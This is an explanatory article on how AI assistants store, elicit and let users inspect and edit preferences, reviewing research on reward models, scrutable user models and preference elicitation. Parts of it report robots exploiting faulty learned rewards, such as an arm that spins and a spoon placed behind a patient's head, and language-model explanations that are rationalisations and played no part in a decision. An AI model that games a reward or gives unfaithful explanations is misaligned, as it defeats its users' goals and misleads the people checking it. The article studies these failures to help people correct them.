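# Representing a user's preferences so that people can check and change them

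## What is a preference representation, and why would a user need to inspect one?

A preference representation is a computer system's stored estimate of what a person wants. Any AI assistant that serves the same person for long needs one. It may be a paragraph of text that a language model reads before it answers, a list of rules that a program checks, or a set of numbers inside a trained model. People who study personalised software call much the same thing a user model or a profile. Economists speak of a utility function, and researchers who train agents by reward speak of a reward function.

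A record of preferences matters most when the user is unavailable. An assistant that books a flight overnight cannot ask its user about every trade-off between price and comfort, so it relies on the preferences it has stored. If those are wrong, the user finds out only after the flight is booked.

### From a preference to a booking

A person has a preference when she would rather have one option than another. Elicitation is gathering evidence about her preferences through questions, choices, edits or conversation. The representation is what the assistant stores from that evidence, and behaviour is what the assistant then does. Elicitation, representation and behaviour can each go wrong. A traveller who likes nonstop flights may never have had the chance to show it. The assistant may have watched her pay for one and stored "likes expensive flights". Or it may have stored the right preference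 but still booked a flight with a stop because the booking site listed that flight at the top.

Suppose this traveller has picked flight A over flight B. Flight A costs $300 more than B, is nonstop and leaves at 10:00; B has one stop and leaves at 06:00. An assistant that will book her next trip could keep a natural-language representation, meaning ordinary sentences that a language model reads before it acts:

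> She prefers nonstop flights and dislikes leaving at dawn, and will pay a few hundred dollars more to have both.

It could keep a symbolic representation, meaning rules, constraints or orderings with a fixed formal meaning that a program can evaluate:

> Take the dearer of two flights only if it is nonstop, leaves at 08:00 or later and costs at most $400 more.

Or it could keep a learned representation, meaning numbers fitted to data. Here the three weights (−1, 2, 2) are enough. Each extra $100 takes one point off a flight's score, and a nonstop route and a late departure each add two.

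All three records favour flight A, but they handle the next case differently. "A few hundred dollars" leaves the language model to decide whether $450 is too much. The rule settles that case, but its answer flips from yes to no between $400 and $401, even though a one-dollar difference matters little to most people. The weights give a graded answer for every combination of price, route and hour, but a person can't interpret "(−1, 2, 2)" without a key. A key is easy to supply for three numbers and much harder to supply for a reward model, which scores an option or a response by how much it predicts a person will like it. Reward models are usually neural networks, so there may be no single number inside one that represents price or departure time.

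This leads to two design goals, controllability and verifiability. Controllability is the degree to which a user's edit to the representation changes the assistant's behaviour as intended, without other changes. If the traveller starts waking early and deletes the words about dawn, the assistant should offer her 06:00 flights again and still account for her preference for nonstop flights. Verifiability is the degree to which people can check whether the representation is true of the person it describes (descriptive accuracy) and whether the assistant acts in line with it (behavioural faithfulness).

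An assistant may faithfully follow an inaccurate record of a user's preferences, or it may hold an accurate record and not follow it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) call the second failure the reward-result gap, meaning the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent's behaviour appears to pursue. They point out that even with a correct reward model, an agent can go wrong because it explored too little or because its training stalled. A user who read such an agent's record and found it all true would feel reassured without good reason.

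### One choice, several explanations

The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person chooses one option over the other. Writing s(A) and s(B) for the scores:

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))]

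Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, an advantage of 1 gives 0.73, and an advantage of 3 gives 0.95. To fit a model, software searches for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) makes the same point about language models, where adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the fit to the data unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show how much better one response is than another, but not how good either is, so a user who finds "score: 7.2" in her record learns nothing from it. The size of the weights is also ambiguous. Doubling them to (−2, 4, 4) keeps every ranking the same but raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. Large weights may mean that the traveller cares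 a great deal, or only that she chooses consistently.

A bigger problem is that different weights can explain the same choice equally well, as the flight example shows. With the weights (−1, 2, 2), flight A's advantage over B is −3 + 2 + 2 = 1. Imagine a traveller who does not mind when she leaves but would pay $400 to avoid a stop. With her weights, (−1, 4, 0), A's advantage is −3 + 4 + 0, which is also 1. Suppose the next choice is between a nonstop at 06:00 and a one-stop at 10:00 that is $100 cheaper.

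| Weights (per $100, nonstop, late departure) | Probability of choosing A over B | Advantage of the 06:00 nonstop over the cheaper 10:00 one-stop | Probability of choosing the 06:00 nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2, 2) | 0.73 | −1 + 2 − 2 = −1 | 0.27 |
| (−1, 4, 0) | 0.73 | −1 + 4 − 0 = 3 | 0.95 |

An assistant that settled on (−1, 4, 0) would book the dawn flight with some confidence. If the traveller's actual preferences are (−1, 2, 2), she would have turned that flight down nearly three times out of four.

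This is under-determination, where several different sets of preferences explain the same observed choices equally well. Any weights fit as well as the two sets in the table if three times the price weight, plus the nonstop weight, plus the late-departure weight equals 1. One example is (⅓, 0, 0), which describes a traveller who cares only about price and prefers to pay more. Offering her A and B a thousand times would not help, because her choices would settle near 73% for A, which is consistent with all of these weights. A different pair can distinguish between some of them. If she takes the one-stop at 10:00, her choice is about fifteen times as probable under (−1, 2, 2) as under (−1, 4, 0).

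A user's words can also help show what she prefers. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also expensive. The booking alone could mean that she likes JetBlue or that she likes expensive flights. Her phrase makes the airline the more likely reason, but it doesn't show whether she would prefer a cheaper fare, all else equal. The researchers paired online workers in a booking game. One player saw a set of weights on eight flight features, hidden from the other player, and described the flight to book. The other had to work out which flight was meant. Across 813 games, the players produced 2,568 descriptions. A model that treated the words as evidence about both the weights and the flight was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that used the words only to identify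 the flight. The researchers assigned the weights at random, so the players weren't describing their own preferences. Even players who tried to describe all of their weights left the trade-offs between features unclear.

The problem is worst when a system only watches what a person does and infers her goals from that, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Leike and colleagues note that a reward of zero for everything always fits, since it makes any behaviour optimal. (Bradley–Terry avoids this, because all-zero weights predict a 50% chance of either choice.) The system can recover the person's reward function if she is fully rational and it can design a series of tasks for her. Some of these assumptions can be dropped, but without any of them the problem has no solution.

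A preference representation may also need to record the user's attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Both think they have a 50% chance of a table at the fashionable restaurant and are certain of getting one at the other. Trying the fashionable restaurant is better on average for each of them. Nate takes the chance, but Kate prefers to be safe and books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant that stored only how much each of them likes each restaurant would treat them alike and choose wrongly for one of them. One could reply, as the paper acknowledges, that Kate simply values reliability and that her weights should include it. But her booking fits both that explanation and the explanation that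 she is averse to risk.

### Why a user would want to look

If the data don't show whether the traveller cares about her departure time, she can settle the question in seconds. If she reads that she "does not mind when she leaves" and this is wrong, she will object. Without a readable record, the assistant has to find out by asking the right question or by booking the wrong flight. The usefulness of the record depends on people recognising their own preferences in a written description, which is plausible for departure times and less obvious for taste in prose.

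A readable record also gives a dissatisfied user something to dispute. Many personalised systems keep a user embedding, a list of numbers that summarises one person's history, and a user it serves badly cannot point to a specific mistake in it. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues for replacing such embeddings with preference models that people can inspect. She argues that users should be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learnt about them, override single items, reset the whole profile, and enter preferences by hand that take precedence over inferred ones. Her position paper gives reasons for these controls but does not test whether people would use them. One of the reasons holds even if the model predicts perfectly. A system can infer a person's politics, health or finances from harmless-looking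 preferences about style and content, and that person may want to know that it has done so whether or not the inference is correct.

How much an error in a preference representation matters also depends on what the assistant is allowed to do. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that a chatbot that only supplies information has its effects mostly through a person, who can ignore it. An agent that acts with little supervision lacks that safeguard. If the weight on departure time is wrong, the chatbot puts a poor suggestion at the top of a list, but the agent buys a non-refundable ticket. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways to build such an agent. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developers set or tightly constrain. The user of a proxy therefore needs to check whether the copy resembles her, while the user of a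 tool needs to know what the developers chose, since that part of the record doesn't describe her.

### When a model predicts well for the wrong reason

Real models often make the same kind of mistake as in the flight example, even when they are trained on plenty of data. They come to rely on a feature that merely accompanied what the person cared about, which researchers call causal misidentification or causal confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a well-known case from CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always to the right during training. Agents can learn to run right when the goal was to get the coin.

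The most systematic demonstration comes from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used three simulated robot tasks, each with a known true reward, which they used to label the better movement in each of 52,326 pairs. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on these labels and tested it on choices held back from training. They then trained one robot to maximize the learned reward and another, for comparison, to maximize the true reward.

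| Task | Accuracy on held-out choices | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

These preference models are excellent by the usual test, but in the reaching task the robot arm folded up and spun. The learned reward scored this behaviour 45 and the behaviour of the robot trained on the true reward 3, so the fault lay in the reward model, not in the robot's training. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded movement had approached the patient's mouth from the front, so minimising the signed distance to the mouth fitted the data about as well as getting close to the mouth. But signed distance keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the learned reward favoured a spoon behind the patient's head.

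Several of the researchers' other findings also apply to records of preferences. In the reaching task, the more irrelevant features they left in the model's input, the worse the robot did. When they added noise to the preferences, a model with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5% that had seen less data. When they hid the position of the food from the reward model, success at feeding fell from 0.97 to 0.04 because the spoon arrived without the food. A flight assistant faces a similar problem if it cannot see why the traveller avoids dawn departures, perhaps because she takes a child to school. Its model will wrongly attribute her choices to the features it does see. In the scratching task, neither more data nor a larger model helped, but performance rose sharply once the researchers added one input recording whether the robot had scratched, a feature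 that anyone could have named. They found many of these faults by inspecting the model with plots of how each input changed the score.

These failure rates can't be assumed to hold for a flight assistant, because the preferences came from a formula, the reward models were small, and a robot that trains for a million steps searches for high scores far more aggressively than software that ranks ten flights from a timetable. But a milder form of the error appears in text models even without that search. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a large collection of chatbot responses rated for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated preferences by weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data. With a correlation of 0.9, the fitted model was right on 67.6% of new examples with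 the same correlation, but on only 57.8% when the correlation was reversed. Guessing gives 50%. With a correlation of 0.6, the figures were 67.8% and 59.7%. The correlation in the full collection is 0.63, so the 0.6 condition is roughly what ordinary data look like.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar raise a second difficulty, confounding, which seems especially relevant to an assistant with a single user. People choose the situations in which they reveal their preferences. If the traveller's employer pays for her trips to Frankfurt and she pays for her trips to the beach, the purpose of the trip affects both the flights she looks at and the one she picks, and a model can wrongly attribute her choice to the destination. In their simulation, some labellers cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and each group wrote its own kind of prompt. When the training data had no mismatched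 cases, in which a labeller with one aim judged the other group's kind of prompt, every design they tried scored just below 55% accuracy on such cases. All the designs improved when more mismatched cases were added to the training data. Using an architecture that separated the description of the text from the judgement of it also helped, as long as the training data included some mismatched cases. Where no architecture can solve the problem, they recommend collecting targeted data and asking people for their reasons.

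Newer models still have this problem. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to suggest why a reward model preferred one response to another, and has to separate real improvements in correctness or relevance from shortcuts such as unnecessary length, formatting and a confident tone.

### The case for prediction alone

There is a serious argument that these problems do not require a readable record. If a model correctly forecasts the traveller's choices, it books what she would have booked, and stating her reasons would not improve the booking. On this view, errors like those above come from the data, and more and better data would fix them. Leike and colleagues accept that, in principle, a large enough model with unlimited data from the right distribution can learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case by storing every answer in a table. They also suggest that some intentions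 may be impossible to state precisely, so that only learning from examples could capture them. Many people, for example, know which hotels they like but cannot say what those hotels have in common. Reducing that taste to three sentences may make the assistant worse at choosing for them.

People also describe their own preferences unreliably. Gârbacea considers the objection that stated preferences often contradict actual choices, and that both shift with mood, context and framing. She applies it to personalisation in general, but it is a particular problem for written records, because a sentence written last spring goes out of date while a model that updates with every choice stays current. She replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, that others, such as tolerance for risk, should vary with the situation, and that a good system should model the difference.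 This only partly defends readable records, because more elaborate models tend to be harder to read.

For some uses, accurate prediction is enough. Someone who plays forty songs a day supplies a great many choices, tomorrow's songs resemble today's, and she can skip a bad guess with one press of a button. The wrong explanation of her choices can then be harmless. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models lost less than two percentage points on familiar examples as the correlation in the training data rose from zero to 0.9. If every nonstop flight on the traveller's route left late and every one-stop left at dawn, the weights (−1, 2, 2) and (−1, 4, 0) would always rank the flights the same way, and she would have no practical reason to care which the assistant used.

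But the argument depends heavily on having "the right distribution". A person who flies six times a year gives an assistant only six choices a year to learn from, most of them on routes she already knows. When she flies somewhere new, or an airline adds a dawn nonstop, the assistant has to extrapolate. High accuracy on held-out choices doesn't show that it will extrapolate well, because those choices come from the same pool as the training data and share its coincidences, as the spoon example showed. More feedback during use would help, and Tien and colleagues found some promise in systems that query for the comparisons they most need, but they describe that part of their work as preliminary. An alternative, penalising the robot for straying from familiar situations, made its behaviour worse. Collecting corrections is also practical only where mistakes do little harm. Leike and colleagues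 contrast choosing music with cleaning a room, and mention emails that a personal assistant should never write, which no user would want to teach it about by example.

The absence of complaints doesn't show that prediction is working. Gârbacea, defending personalised models against the claim that averaged ones are good enough, notes that satisfied users have no alternative to compare against. Similarly, a traveller whose assistant never shows her the flights it passed over may be content with dawn departures because she believes there are no other flights.

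Even if a model predicted a user's choices perfectly, she would still need a way to tell it when she decides to change. Suppose the traveller resolves to take trains within Europe from now on. Everything the model knows about her suggests otherwise, and if it learns only from her choices, she will have to overrule it several times before it adapts. She could instead tell it in one sentence. Leike and colleagues similarly observe that it is far easier to say you want coffee every morning at eight than to get up and make it at eight for several days while a machine watches. In this case, the traveller needs to be able to change the record of her preferences more than she needs to see it.

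### From scrutable user models to reward models

Researchers were building preference representations that users could inspect well before language models. Early personalised systems often sorted people into stereotypes such as beginner and expert. A wrong label distorted everything that followed from it, so there was good reason to let people see the label. Judy Kay of the University of Sydney centred her work on this. Kay (1994), in *The um toolkit for cooperative user modelling*, described software that she and her colleagues had used to build coaches for a text editor and an adviser on films. It included tools that let users view their own models and help make sure they were correct.

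In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) uses "scrutability" to mean that users can see what a system's model of them contains and where it came from. Her example is Jane, who reads a personalised newspaper called Mynews. If Mynews shows Jane a story about a Flipper film, she should be able to find the entry on such films in her user model and see what produced it, perhaps her own high ratings of children's films about animals or orders she placed with an online service. Kay's main reason was that users should feel in control. She also found support in the European data-protection directive of 1995, which required that people receive their data in an "intelligible form" with information about its source.

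In *Learner Control*, an article on teaching software from the same year, Kay wanted students to be able to correct their models as well as see them. She also wanted them to run what-if experiments, in which they would pretend to know far more than they did, see how the teacher responded, then undo the change. She expected visible models to make programmers more accountable and to answer the complaint that such systems infer too much from too little. She also saw that students might not understand the models they could see. A student who opens her model of arithmetic and finds an entry for "minuend", the number from which one subtracts another, cannot judge or control the entry until someone explains the word. A later evaluation from the same university, *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, supports both her proposal and her caution. Participants could generally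 understand how a system called Tutor3 had adapted its material to them and how to change that, but the evaluation also exposed what its report calls serious challenges.

Kay's models contained named entries, but a reward model fitted to comparisons has none. By 2018, when Leike and colleagues set out reward modelling as a research agenda for aligning agents with their users, the problem had become how to recover something a person could read. They planned to learn what the user wants separately from how to achieve it, partly because anyone who understands the reward function knows what the agent is optimising for. They also suggested natural language as a convenient way for people to give feedback and a possible route to much better interpretability. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) later proposed making a short, editable text the recommender's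 only information about its user, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) aims to put a trained preference model's inferences into language that people can edit.

The agenda also warned that what a reward model has learnt may not correspond to any short phrase. Researchers would probably have to train the model to be describable, without producing rationalisations, which are explanations that sound right but played no part in the decision. Suppose the flight assistant runs on the weights (−1, 4, 0) and a language model, asked to explain the choice of flight A, writes that the traveller likes nonstop flights and late departures. The explanation fits the booking and is true of the traveller, so she approves it. The next morning the assistant books her on the 06:00 flight, because it gives departure time a weight of 0.

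## How can an assistant find out what a person prefers?

The traveller who ends up on the 06:00 flight could have avoided it by answering one question about her mornings. An assistant can learn about her preferences in several ways. It can offer her two flights and record which she takes, have her mark a batch of flights as acceptable or not, ask her to write down what she wants, interview her, or ask why she chose as she did. It can also learn from her corrections to its work. All of these methods take up her time, and none captures everything she prefers.

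| Evidence | What it reveals | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two options | Which she prefers and, over many choices, roughly by how much, but not why | Seconds per choice, but the assistant needs many |
| Labels on examples | Her verdict on whole options, including combinations she would never think to describe | Seconds per label, and someone has to supply realistic examples |
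| Written instructions | General rules in her own words | Minutes of composition, and she has to foresee the awkward cases herself |
| Answers to questions | Points she would not have thought to mention | Less composition, but the questioner picks the topics |
| Reasons for a choice | Which features mattered and, by omission, which did not | A sentence per choice, and she has to know her own reasons |

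Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, write the trade-off as a quantity to minimise:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂(s))

Here f is the user's own way of judging options, s is whatever she has supplied (labels, a paragraph, a transcript), and f̂(s) is the model's imitation of her judgement based on s. C measures the effort she spent supplying s, for example in words typed. A measures how much the imitation differs from her real judgements, and α and β set the weight of each term. A thousand comparisons might bring A close to zero, but that is too much work for someone booking a flight.

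### Asking which features mattered

Giving a reason for a choice takes a person little extra effort, and it can considerably narrow the range of preferences that would explain the choice. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a user compares two options and then says which features mattered to her. The software treats the features she leaves out as irrelevant to that choice, and creates further comparisons by swapping them between the two options and keeping her verdict.

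In the flight example, the weights (−1, 2, 2) and (−1, 4, 0) explained the traveller's choice of flight A equally well. Suppose she adds that she weighed the price against the stop. She didn't mention the hour, so the software swaps the departure times and records that she would still choose the nonstop, now at 06:00, over the one-stop at 10:00, even though the nonstop costs $300 more. Under (−1, 4, 0), the nonstop's advantage is −3 + 4 = 1, so the probability of that choice is 0.73. Under (−1, 2, 2), the advantage is −3 + 2 − 2 = −3, so the probability is 0.05. Her remark therefore favours (−1, 4, 0) by about fifteen to one, which is as much as the assistant could have learned from a second, well-chosen pair of flights.

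This could go wrong because people leave out what they take for granted. If the traveller thought it too obvious to mention that nobody wants to leave at dawn, the software has invented a choice she would never make and treated it like her real ones. Peng and colleagues limit this problem by swapping only the values in the pair she saw, without assuming that the feature never matters to her. They also ask which option she prefers on each feature alone. She would say that she prefers the lower price, which would rule out the strange weights (⅓, 0, 0).

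In simulations with mushrooms that varied in six features, the method needed fewer comparisons to reach an accurate reward model than learning from choices alone. It helped most when only one feature mattered. The method also did better than learning from choices alone on 20 sets of weights from Lin and colleagues' booking game, where GPT-4 turned the players' descriptions into lists of relevant features.

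Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people, in groups of twelve, to answer 30 queries each. People who compared every feature took longer than people who only chose between mushrooms, and found the task harder. People who compared every feature and also described the important ones did not differ significantly from those who only chose. This is odd, because they did more work than the slower group, but chance differences between such small groups may explain it. The researchers gave all 36 people scoring rules to apply, so they knew exactly which features mattered, whereas a real traveller may be less sure why she dislikes a flight.

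### Letting a language model ask the questions

Someone who writes instructions can say anything she likes, but nothing prompts her to cover what she has forgotten. Someone who labels examples can have software pick the most useful example to show next (this is active learning), but she can only answer yes or no. Li and colleagues wanted free answers and adaptive questions together. Their method, generative active task elicitation or GATE, has a language model interview the user:

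1. The researchers give the model a description of the task and the conversation so far, and instruct it to write the most informative next question, short and free of jargon.
2. The user answers at whatever length she likes, and the exchange joins the transcript.
3. The interview continues for five minutes.
4. A language model reads the transcript together with a new item, and writes a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that this user would say yes to it.

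The transcript itself represents the user's preferences, and the model's weights don't change. The user can therefore read the representation, although it isn't organised for reading.

GATE has three versions, each with a different kind of question. In the first, the model asks open questions, such as what hobbies the user has and why she likes them. In the second, it asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether she enjoys articles about health. In the third, it makes up edge cases for her to judge, such as the title and description of an article on fusion cuisine. Li and colleagues also tried unrestricted conversation in early experiments, but the model repeated itself and lost track of the task.

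GATE was tested on three tasks. In the first, the model predicted which of 16 magazine and newspaper articles a person would want to read. In the second, it predicted her verdict on 28 scenarios in which someone steals a loaf of bread. In the third, it predicted which of 54 strings of text she would judge to be well-formed email addresses. This last task tests beliefs more than preferences, but it has many edge cases. The 388 participants each used one method on one task, with 19 to 31 people for each combination. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 asked the questions and made the predictions, so the results describe interviewers of that generation.

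On all three tasks, Li and colleagues compared GATE with a paragraph that participants wrote in up to five minutes. On the article task, they also compared it with labels on random news articles and with active learning, which drew articles in turn from 15 clusters. They scored each method by how much it raised the probability that the model gave to the user's actual answer, compared with a model that had no information about the user. They added up this improvement over the five minutes, so methods that improved the predictions sooner scored higher.

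Open questions beat every alternative on articles and email addresses, and did about as well as a written paragraph on the bread scenarios. The email result is less impressive because the written paragraphs in that task made predictions slightly worse than having no information about the user. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Of the three versions of GATE, only the one with edge cases did significantly better than having no information in the email task. When Li and colleagues looked only at accuracy after the full five minutes, many of GATE's advantages were no longer statistically significant. The interviews mostly produced good predictions sooner and then stopped improving them.

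An equally important reason to use interviews is that participants found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding, especially when they only had to answer yes or no or judge an example. People who wrote paragraphs also overestimated how much they had covered. Among those who wrote about their taste in articles, the average rating of their own coverage fell from 5.3 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale after they saw the test articles. For the bread scenarios, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8. A user may likewise overestimate how well the instructions she wrote for her assistant cover her preferences.

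The quality of an interview depends on the interviewer, though. When Li and colleagues used Mixtral, an open model, it predicted about as well as GPT-4 but tended to stay on one topic for too long. One participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and the model was still asking about it more than ten questions later. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the model asked about articles on running as preparation for a post-apocalyptic world.

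A newer model can also make worse predictions from the same transcript. One participant said that an email address did not need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an ordinary address that had one. GPT-4 predicted this correctly. GPT-4o followed the transcript more closely, although it was a poor guide to what the participant would accept, and predicted a rejection based on the earlier answer. GPT-4o's predictions on the email task were also weaker overall.

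### Having users criticise an agent

People may find it easier to say how an agent should behave when they can see examples of behaviour. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system for this called interactive-reflective dialogue alignment. The user names a value, such as respect. The software groups similar recordings of an agent's behaviour and shows her a typical one from each group. She says whether the agent was respectful and why.

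A language model then guesses which features she is using and suggests others. It might propose that she cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and ask whether it should also matter that the agent picks up litter or takes other agents' apples. She responds, and if her view has changed she can go back and judge the recordings again. Next the software looks for the recording that the model is least sure about, using

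U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The user explains her judgement of the most uncertain recording, and her explanation is added to the conversation. A language model reads the whole conversation before it judges any new behaviour. Blair and colleagues call this a verbal reward model, and each user has her own.

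The researchers ran two studies. In one, 21 people judged whether an agent on a small simulated farm behaved respectfully towards its neighbours. In the other, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. After the dialogue, every participant labelled the same 50 scenarios. They tested the models on 20 of these and used the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison.

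| | Farm, 21 people | Self-driving car, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Accuracy, version without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Accuracy, network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Accuracy, network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average time for the dialogue | 16 min | 18 min |
| Average time to label 50 scenarios | 14 min | 12 min |

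The farm figures average the accuracy on respectful and on disrespectful behaviour, so guessing gives 50%. Blair and colleagues describe the advantage of reflection as 9 to 12%, meaning percentage points. The farm result is fairly solid, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13 points. The other study had nine people, so its interval is wider, at 4 to 27 points.

Blair and colleagues emphasise that the dialogue needs few examples, four on the farm and six for the car. But it takes more of the user's time. At the pace in the table, a person would label 30 car scenarios in about seven minutes, and the network trained on those labels was 14 points more accurate than an 18-minute dialogue. (Participants labelled after the dialogue, so they had some practice.) The network had an advantage because it received each scenario as 26 numbers that already described who was at risk and whether they were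 crossing legally. Networks trained on one person's labelled images of the same scenes reached only 67%. On the farm, where the network received only the positions of agents, apples and litter, the dialogue did better. So conversation seems most useful when nobody has yet worked out which features matter.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from reflection. According to an earlier account of the same studies, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), participants used only the full system, and the researchers built the comparison from what each person had said before the reflective step. (The 2025 account says the comparison also included the uncertain examples. The accounts also name different language models, GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and GPT-3.5 in 2025.) On the 2024 description, the reflective version had more of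 the user's words to work from. It also had an advantage if the dialogue changed someone's idea of respect, because her labels followed the new idea while the comparison's predictions were based on the old one.

The interviews suggest that this happened. Several participants began with a simple definition, such as staying in one's own orchard, and revised it after seeing the examples or the system's suggestions. Some said the suggestions had led them to consider things they had not thought of.

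### When the question shapes the answer

If the system's suggestions changed a participant's definition of respect, the system may not have *found out* what she preferred. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research to argue that people often assemble their preferences when someone asks. People like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. They can rank the same options differently depending on whether they choose between them, rate them or put a price on them. The order of survey questions affects the answers. Choosing something can also raise a person's opinion of it, mostly when her initial preference was weak or uncertain, which is when an assistant has most reason to ask.

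An assistant could ask the traveller whether she would pay $400 to avoid a dawn start, or whether she would get up at four to save $400. The two questions describe the same pair of flights, but she might well say yes to both, which would be a contradiction.

Kanwal and Tran express this by moving preferences inside the system that the assistant affects. In their model the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and her beliefs b develop together:

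(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here aₜ is what the assistant does, and mₜ is how it presents information, frames the options and asks for input. A standard reward model leaves out mₜ because it treats θ as fixed, whatever anyone asks.

Li and colleagues looked for such an effect and found none. For each test item, about as many people said yes after a GATE interview as after writing a paragraph. This is decent evidence that the model's questions did not push people in a common direction. It doesn't rule out changes in individual views, since shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a group average. The comparison group had also just spent up to five minutes thinking about the subject, which may change a person's mind as much as an interview does.

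One reply is that a changed preference may be a better one. A participant who had never considered litter, and who now thinks a respectful agent should pick it up, has arguably learned something about her own view. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) want systems that learn from people to give more weight to decisions that followed longer deliberation, and to estimate how a person would act if she were more thoughtful and better informed. This seems right, but a person can give the same answer whether she has thought harder or followed a hint. To find out which, one could ask her again a week later, or ask the question with the opposite slant. Blair and colleagues collected their labels straight after the dialogue, so their studies don't show which of the two happened.

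Kanwal and Tran accept that influence is unavoidable and propose to govern it through meta-preferences, which are limits on how a system may change a person. One of them, reflective endorsement, requires that the person still approve of what happened when she looks back with her later preferences. But a system that has shaped those preferences may get her approval too easily. They also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences, though they present the mathematics as a starting point, and how much shift is acceptable remains a matter of judgement.

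A more practical reply is to keep the record open to revision. The assistant can store the date and the exact question with each answer. If the traveller says yes to both versions of the $400 question, the assistant can mark the matter as unsettled and ask her again when she is booking a real flight. This works well for answers that go out of date, but less well for framing, because the wording of the follow-up question can also influence her answer. For example, "You don't mind early flights. Is that still right?" encourages her to say yes.

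### Recording reasons, values or norms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preference is a thin concept, which would apply even if questions had no influence on anyone. Saying that the traveller prefers the later flight ranks two options without giving her reason. If she avoids dawn flights because of the school run, she may be happy to leave at 06:00 in August, when school is out, but not if she avoids them because she sleeps badly.

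They also doubt that people can always rank their options. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent this. At best, it can give the two options equal scores, but then a slightly higher salary in one country should settle her choice, and it probably wouldn't.

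They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. The person evaluates each option separately by the standards she cares about, weighs these against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The middle step may leave some options unranked. They conclude that an assistant serving one person across many areas of life should aim for the ideal of a good assistant rather than try to satisfy her preferences. They allow that learned rewards can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other. Booking flights seems to be such a task, unlike advising someone on whether to emigrate.

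The traveller's record could also include her reasons and some norms for the assistant. "She takes her daughter to school" is as easy to store as "she dislikes leaving at dawn", and it also applies to trains and meetings. A norm such as "ask before buying anything non-refundable" protects her even when the assistant has misjudged her tastes. But the assistant still has to find out what she values and what she means by it. In Blair and colleagues' farm study, all the participants started from the same value, respect, but between them they judged it by 12 different features, and only one pair used the same set. The word "respect" did little to predict a participant's verdicts until she had judged some cases. A general standard for good assistants wouldn't settle whether this traveller minds a 06:00 departure either.

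Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that, according to some psychologists, the reasons people give typically justify their actions without having caused them. They reply that such justifications are still useful to an assistant that is meant to act in ways its user would endorse. Justifications are less useful for predicting what the user will do, which is what Peng and colleagues use reasons for when they turn a remark into new data.

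Despite this objection, people may still have preferences to find out. GATE transcripts improved predictions about articles and moral scenarios that the interviews had not covered, even though Li and colleagues had told participants to follow their intuition over their earlier answers. People evidently brought something fairly stable to the interview, at least for the length of a session. But where a preference is weak, the wording of the question may help to create it. In those cases, "is this true of her?" has a definite answer only if we specify when and how someone asked. Some entries should also read "undecided", because a forced choice would record a preference that she does not have.

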